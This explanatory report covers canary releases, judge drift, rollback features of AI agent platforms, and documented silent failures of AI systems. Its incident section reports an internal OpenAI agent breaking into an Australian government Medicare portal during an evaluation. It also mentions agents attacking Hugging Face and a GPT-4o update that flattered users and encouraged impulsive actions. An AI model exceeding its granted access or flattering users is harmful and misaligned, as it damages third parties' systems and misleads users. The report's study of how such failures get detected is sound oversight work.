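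Li uses anchors, which are old items with fixed human labels, to distinguish changes in the agent from changes in the judge. The current judge grades one anchor after every few live items. A change in the agent cannot affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human labels, the judge has changed. When the main score triggers an alarm, the monitor waits for a set number of items to see whether the anchor scores trigger one too. If they do, it attributes the alarm to the judge.

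In one test, Li gave the same judge a stricter prompt. With 200 anchors, one graded after every five items, and a wait of 300 items, the monitor wrongly flagged the agent in 10 of 120 runs on a set of assistant replies and in none of 120 on a set of summaries. With 50 anchors, one graded after every 20 items, the main alarm usually came first. After a larger simulated change in the judge, this weaker setup wrongly flagged the agent in 48 of 60 runs on the replies and 58 of 60 on the summaries. Li made these changes deliberately on existing datasets, so the results do not show how often judges change in live services.

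A canary is partly protected against changes in the judge, because the same judge grades both versions at the same time. If the judge becomes stricter, both scores fall and the difference between them may change little. On a CUSUM chart that compares the service with its own past, a stricter judge can look like a drop in quality.

### Ways to shorten the wait

**The shop could grade every canary session.** Grading a random 10% of all sessions takes 2,000 grades a day but covers only 100 canary sessions. The same 2,000 grades could cover all 1,000 canary sessions and 1,000 of the old version's, which would cut the wait from 19 days to two if the grades are correct. Statistical adjustment can shorten the wait further. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) used regression to remove some of the random variation from a streaming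 company's canary data, which shortened the test. The shop could adjust for request type, because a canary that happens to receive more refund cases may look worse than it is.

**The shop can run tasks with known answers.** It can create test customers and orders for these tasks and run them at any time. It could put 1,860 such tasks through each version in a few hours, without exposing a customer or using a judge. If it keeps running them after the release, it can also detect changes in the hosted model or the tools. For example, if a service began to ignore a filter, a database query with a known count would soon return the wrong number.

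These tasks need a safe place to write. The simulator described in Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* can intercept a tool call and return prepared data or an error. However, a simulated tool cannot reveal a fault in the real one, so the shop should also run read-only tasks against the live services. Running 100 tasks 19 times each gives precise results for those 100 tasks, but is weaker evidence about the requests customers will send. Google warns that an agent that passes every test can still get worse a week after launch, when it receives inputs that nobody wrote a test for.

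**Replaying the same inputs through both versions** removes much of the random variation, because many sessions are easy or hard for both. Suppose both versions fail on 3% of inputs, only the old one fails on another 1%, and only the new one fails on another 3%. The failure rates are still 4% and 6%, but the shop needs about 780 inputs instead of 1,860 sessions per group. If the two versions failed independently, replay would not reduce the number.

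The inputs can come from all 20,000 daily sessions, so the shop doesn't have to wait for the canary to collect them. But a recorded conversation stops being realistic once the new version gives a different reply, because the customer's next message answered the old one. The shop can replay first messages without this problem, but longer conversations require a simulated customer. The shop also has to block real payments during a replay.

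Some events should never happen, such as a refund larger than the customer's payment. If the old version has no such cases and an exact check finds one in the canary, the shop can stop the release without a statistical test. A fault that affects one session in 200 has a 95% chance of appearing within 600 sessions, which take about 14 hours.

This rule requires a check that almost never raises false alarms, because even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would stop a faultless canary on about 63% of days. The rule also doesn't suit events that the old version already causes occasionally, because one more would not show that the new version is worse.

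### What rollout and agent platforms offer in 2026

Among four large vendors, LaunchDarkly describes the most automation:

| Product | Use of quality scores | What is automatic | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaunchDarkly guarded rollouts | Judge scores can serve as release metrics | Test and, if the customer turns it on, rollback | Which metrics to use, and whether to dismiss an alert |
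| AWS AgentCore A/B tests | Evaluators score live sessions for two versions | Scoring and statistical comparison | When to stop and which version gets the traffic |
| Google Agent Platform | Online monitors score sampled traces | Scoring and alerts | Each version's share of traffic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Evaluators score quality, safety and task completion | Scoring and alerts | Whether a proposed fix goes live |

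A guarded rollout is LaunchDarkly's form of canary release. LaunchDarkly's *Guarded rollouts* defines a regression as a statistically significant negative effect on a chosen metric. The customer can set the software to send a notification or roll back the release when it detects one. LaunchDarkly's *Managing guarded rollouts* adds that the software recalculates results about every ten seconds and has used sequential tests for averages and percentiles since January 2026.

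Even if the customer has turned automatic rollback off, a rollback still happens if the actual sizes of the two groups don't match the expected sizes, or if the sample is too small to detect a regression by the end of the rollout. A customer with little canary traffic would therefore return to the old version for lack of evidence.

LaunchDarkly's *Guarded Rollouts for AI Configs* (July 2025) gave a rise in failed model calls as its example of a rollback metric. In November, McCarthy (2025) announced in *Online Evaluations for AI Configs (Beta)* that judge scores for accuracy, relevance and toxicity would also become release metrics.

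LaunchDarkly's *Online evaluations* limits the use of these scores in guarded rollouts to "completion mode", which is separate from its agent mode. For agents, it tells developers to call the judge from their own code. Elsewhere, LaunchDarkly says customers can attach custom judges to agent-mode configurations too, and in its product announcement it promises automatic rollback of agent versions based on quality, cost or latency. It is therefore not entirely clear from the documentation which agents can use the feature without additional code.

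In LaunchDarkly's code example, the judge receives an input text and an output text, so the shop would have to add the tool calls. The company suggests starting by scoring 10% to 20% of traffic and comparing the judge's scores with human judgment. At those sampling rates, the standard test would take 47 to 93 days with a judge as accurate as the shop's.

AWS automates the measurement but leaves the decision to a person. In AWS's *A/B testing*, a gateway assigns each session to one of two versions, evaluators score the sessions, and the service calculates a p-value for each evaluator, counting values below 0.05 as significant. AWS says customers can check the results at any time without affecting their validity, but it does not name the statistical method. Someone then stops the test and changes the traffic rule. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance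 in preview* (2026) also says that the customer must approve every change the service recommends.

Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a loop that scores sampled traces about every ten minutes and exports the scores to Google's general monitoring service. According to Google Cloud's *Manage revisions and traffic*, all traffic goes to the newest version by default, or an operator can set each version's percentage by hand. Neither guide describes a rollback triggered by scores, but the shop could write a script to do this, since programs can access both the scores and the traffic settings.

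Microsoft (2026) similarly describes scoring live agents and sending alerts through its monitoring service. Microsoft's Foundry can also propose a fix and compare it with the current version on replayed scenarios, but Microsoft calls the proposal "a starting point for validation, not an automatic production change".

These descriptions explain what the products can do but not how well they work. There appear to be no published results on score-driven rollbacks of live agents, such as how many were justified or how long the faults lasted. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* is the closest published work, but it describes a decision made before customers use the new version.

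### Automatic rollback or a person's confirmation

The main argument for automatic rollback is that it acts quickly when nobody is watching. LaunchDarkly contrasts a 3 a.m. rollback with a team that plans to review samples the next day. The company sells automatic rollback, but the argument is sound for severe faults. If a release that fails in 24% of sessions already receives all the traffic, waiting 12 hours for an engineer adds about 2,000 wrong answers. Returning to a version that worked yesterday is also usually low-risk.

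Waiting for an engineer does much less harm during a canary. At 5% of traffic, the release that raises failures from 4% to 6% would produce about ten additional wrong answers in 12 hours. Waiting lets the engineer read some of the flagged sessions, check whether the judge has changed, and find out whether the fault lies in a tool that both versions use, which a rollback would not fix.

False alarms strengthen the case for confirmation. Suppose one release in ten is as bad as this one, and the shop makes 100 releases. A properly timed test would catch 8 of the 10 bad releases and wrongly roll back about 2 of the 90 good ones. If the shop instead repeated the ordinary test daily for 20 days, it would wrongly roll back about 11 good releases, so more than half of its rollbacks would be mistakes. False alarms also lead developers to look for faults that do not exist, as Lindon and colleagues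 warn.

A rule can also act automatically in clear cases and leave unclear ones to an engineer. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that promotes a build if all its quality measures reach their targets and rejects it if any measure falls far short, for example below 70% of the target. If a measure narrowly misses, engineers review the build. In a live canary, the shop could roll back automatically after a proven violation or a very large drop, and hold traffic at 5% while an engineer examines a smaller drop. If the engineer doesn't answer by a set deadline, the software could restore the old version.

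Either way, the shop has to make sure that it can roll back. AWS recommends practicing rollbacks, because an untested procedure may not work when a team needs it. On Google's platform, changing an agent's gateway connection permanently retires every earlier version, so an operator who wants the old behavior back has to redeploy it as a new version. LaunchDarkly's software does not roll back other settings that depend on the one it restores. A rollback also protects only future customers, so those who were already falsely promised a refund will get their money only if someone searches the traces for them.

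## How long silent failures have lasted and who noticed them

A rollback can't start until someone notices a failure. In the best-documented failures of live AI systems, that took from a few days to almost two months, and user complaints often revealed the problem.

Suppose a new version of the shop's agent starts promising refunds without issuing them. The time until the shop fixes this has several parts:

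1. **The failure begins.** On March 2, the agent promises the first refund that it doesn't issue.
2. **Evidence exists.** From the same minute, the trace lacks a payment call and the refund table lacks an entry.
3. **Someone who can act learns of it.** On March 12, a customer asks where her money is, and a support worker passes the complaint to an engineer.
4. **Someone confirms it.** On March 13, the engineer finds other promised refunds that are missing.
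5. **Someone stops it.** On March 14, the shop restores the old version.

Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until someone able to act learns of it. Here it was ten days. A program that compared the agent's claims with the refund table could have shortened the delay, but a faster rollback would not have. If the support worker had dismissed the complaint as a misunderstanding, the delay would have continued even though a customer had noticed the problem.

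### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. The bugs also degraded answers in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, although they were not in an agent's own code.

| Bug | Start | Share affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | September 4 |
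| Corrupted output | August 25 | Not published | September 2 |
| Faulty word selection | August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both) | Not published | September 4 for Claude Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Claude Opus 3 |

The routing error sent ordinary requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platform on September 16 and Amazon's on September 18.

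The corrupted output came from a configuration mistake on one type of chip. The mistake occasionally gave a high probability to characters that should have been very unlikely, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug affected how the model chooses its next word. The model calculates a probability for each possible word and picks at random from the most likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate search to find those quickly, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the problem it was written for. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

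Users began to report worse answers in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the routing error began. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change.

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks performance, and tries the change on a small canary group. The evaluations did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small initial share of misrouted requests would also have been hard to detect. Suppose the model normally fails 20% of an evaluation's tasks, each task takes one request, and every misrouted request fails. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then raise the failure rate only to 20.6%. By the formula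 used for the shop's canary, detecting that increase would take about 62,000 runs with the error and as many without it. At the peak misrouting rate of 16%, about 180 runs of each kind would be enough.

Anthropic's privacy rules then slowed confirmation. They restrict when the company's engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from examining many of the failed answers.

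Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken systems more reliably and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and replaced the approximate search with an exact one. It also planned tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep reporting problems.

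### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

About half a year later, users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect developers who called the models directly.

| Change | Start | End | What testing had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks |
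| Memory bug | March 26 | April 10 | No problem in code reviews, automated tests or use by Anthropic's staff |
| Prompt line to shorten answers | April 16 | April 20 | No decline in several weeks of internal testing |

Anthropic names the models involved but does not give the share of users affected by any of the changes.

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. This was not strictly a silent failure, since tests had shown a small loss and a message in the product explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed with the default. So for most of the 34 days, Anthropic knew about the complaints but still considered the trade-off acceptable.

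The memory bug is a clearer example of a silent failure. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can later see why it made an edit or called a tool. The harness was supposed to delete old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working, but with less and less record of why it had done things. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

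Two unrelated changes made the bug hard to reproduce. One was an experiment that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

The bug probably did change one technical measurement, how often requests failed to find a stored copy of earlier text. Claude Code reuses these copies to make requests cheaper, and the repeated deletions prevented this. Anthropic believes that this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. An alert on this measurement might have exposed the bug earlier, although it would not have shown that the agent was forgetting its reasons.

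The prompt line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. They withdrew the line four days after its release. This was the shortest of the six delays at Anthropic, but the engineers were already looking for causes of declining quality.

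The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its own use reproduced the problems. The continuous evaluations promised in 2025 might not have helped, because the new faults were in the harness and its settings, not in the servers that run the model. A test session can also trigger the memory bug only if it sits idle for an hour.

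Anthropic has since decided to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the prompt. Changes that might reduce intelligence will get a longer trial period and a gradual release. Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. In a later test, Claude Opus 4.7 found the memory bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not find it.

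### A faster rollback at OpenAI

OpenAI reversed a bad ChatGPT update much sooner. On April 25, 2025, it released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began the rollback on April 28, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The next day, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and still under way for paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

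Users discovered this failure too. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive praise, even for delusions and destructive ideas. The failure was probably easier to notice because it occurred in a chat model rather than an agent. Users could see the fault in the text itself, without comparing a claim with a database. It also affected the default model of a service with about 500 million users, and a three-day-old update was an obvious possible cause. By contrast, the memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

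### An agent that broke into a government portal

A harmful action can stay hidden for longer if nobody reads the agent's output. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was unreleased and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The breach happened during an evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), but the portal was a live public service.

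Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
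| September 11 | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

The agent got the server to run instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information it obtained included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

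The detection delay differed between the two organizations that could act. OpenAI, which could investigate its own agent and warn the government, learned of the breach after about 54 days, but Services Australia, which could repair the portal, learned of it only after 84 days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion and that the government's investigation will examine this failure.

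OpenAI already had evidence of the breach but had not read it. It found the breach in a review of billions of old evaluation and training runs, which it started after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, so few operators could afford to search their old traces on this scale.

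OpenAI then waited about four weeks before telling the agency by email. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that it should have shared partial information sooner. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where no one read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

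Even a failure that is detected quickly can take hours to stop. In another incident, on September 20, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the run continued until about two and a half hours had passed, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

### Twenty-two incidents in one system

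Wu reports silent failures lasting 13 hours to 60 days in his personal-assistant system. During the 13-hour failure, the assistant sent only empty replies. The range is approximate at both ends, because he also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed, and checks that ran empty code "for months".

The 60 days include both the time before Wu noticed the failure and time he spent looking for its cause. During this period, backups to an external disk failed because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to the disk. Wu calls the 60 days both a silence and an investigation. He tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks, so for part of the time he knew about the problem but not its cause. Even so, he estimates that silent failures generally took 10 to 100 times as long to detect as to repair.

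Wu argues that the delay in noticing a fault depended on how far the fault was from anything that observed it, not on how complex the code was. Tests or the next run usually exposed bugs inside a script quickly. Faults between components lasted longer, for example when a finished program was never added to the schedule, or when the operating system denied it access.

In one case, a component looked for a configuration file in three places, but the installation process had put it in a fourth. The component ran without its filter for five days and wrote a line about this in its log, which nobody read. In another case, a program that monitored other programs was down for seven days because nothing monitored it. The argument fits these two simple faults, but it rests on Wu's own sorting of 22 incidents and not on a statistical test.

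People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output. A reader might notice that a digest seemed shallow, that a message had arrived in two parts, or that the previous day's analysis was missing. The system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none of them. Wu points out that this is partly a selection effect, because any fault that a test caught before release never became a silent incident.

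Wu also concedes that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. He owns the system and receives its output, so he can act as soon as he notices a fault. The shop's customers read what its agent writes, but they can't inspect the traces or restore an old version. When they notice a fault, the detection delay gets shorter only if they complain and someone passes the complaint on.

Wu now sets aside half an hour each week for reviewing the output, with no programming allowed. A language model also checks the previous day's output for faults. It has found real ones, including a fabrication, but it once flagged a complete text as cut off. Wu concludes that such a reviewer needs the same testing as the system it reviews.

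### Who finds incidents at Microsoft

A much larger collection shows how often people find problems that automated monitors miss. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analyzed hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. They compared services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, with Microsoft's other cloud services:

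| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people found | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors found | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among incidents from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents from people | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents from monitors | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

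The study's "false alarm rate" is the share of reported incidents that were not real, so precision was 89.0% for the generative AI monitors and 96.2% for the others.

The 38.3% covers all kinds of incidents, most of them not silent. In a smaller set of severe incidents, Chen and colleagues classified 49.8% as degraded performance and 35.7% as failed deployments. Conventional alerts can often detect both. The other 14.5% were "invalid inference", in which the service returned a result without an error but the content was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. Users often reported these, although the study gives no exact share. If the severe incidents are typical, invalid inference would account for less than half of the 38.3% even if people had found every case.

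Immature monitoring probably explains much of the rest, since 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other services. The figures may therefore have improved since February 2024. They also describe model services in general, not agents that use tools to carry out tasks. Wu's 70% is higher at least partly because he counted only failures that automated indicators had missed.

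Incidents found by people also took longer to resolve than those found by monitors. A monitor's report usually names the affected service and often includes a link to repair instructions. Engineers had to hand off to another team 14.3% of the generative AI incidents found by people and about 9% of those found by monitors. The study does not report how long incidents went unnoticed, so it cannot show whether people also took longer than monitors to notice them.

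### What the published cases leave out

Most public accounts give the start and the end of a failure more precisely than the moment when someone recognized it. Many of the times in this table therefore run to the fix and are longer than the detection delay:

| Failure | Time | Who or what revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, routing error | 30 days to the fix | Users |
| Anthropic, corrupted output | 8 days to the rollback | An investigation prompted by users |
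| Anthropic, faulty word selection | 9–10 days to the rollback for Haiku 3.5, 17–18 for Opus 3 | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5, user reports for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code, lower default effort | 34 days to the reversal | Users, soon after the change |
| Claude Code, memory bug | 15 days to the fix | Users |
| Claude Code, prompt line | 4 days to the reversal | Broader evaluations, in an investigation prompted by users |
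| ChatGPT, flattering update | 3 days to the start of the rollback | Users |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 54 days until OpenAI knew, 84 until Services Australia knew | OpenAI's review of old runs, then its email |
| Wu's system, 22 incidents | 13 hours to 60 days of silence | A person reading the output in about 70% of cases |

The table includes only failures that somebody noticed and published an account of, so it is not a random sample. Companies have little reason to write about a bad release that they stopped within an hour during a canary deployment, and leaving out such cases makes typical delays look longer than they are. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was sharing more technical detail than usual because of the scope and complexity of the bugs.

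Failures that nobody has found are also missing from the record, which makes delays look shorter than they are. Wu's longest delay, for example, is not an upper limit. Users also seem better at noticing failures than they are, because many of the failures they can't notice never become public.

OpenAI's review searches old runs directly, so it depends less on complaints. It covers runs back to November 2025, so the oldest failures it finds could have gone unnoticed for almost a year. By early October 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of security incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.
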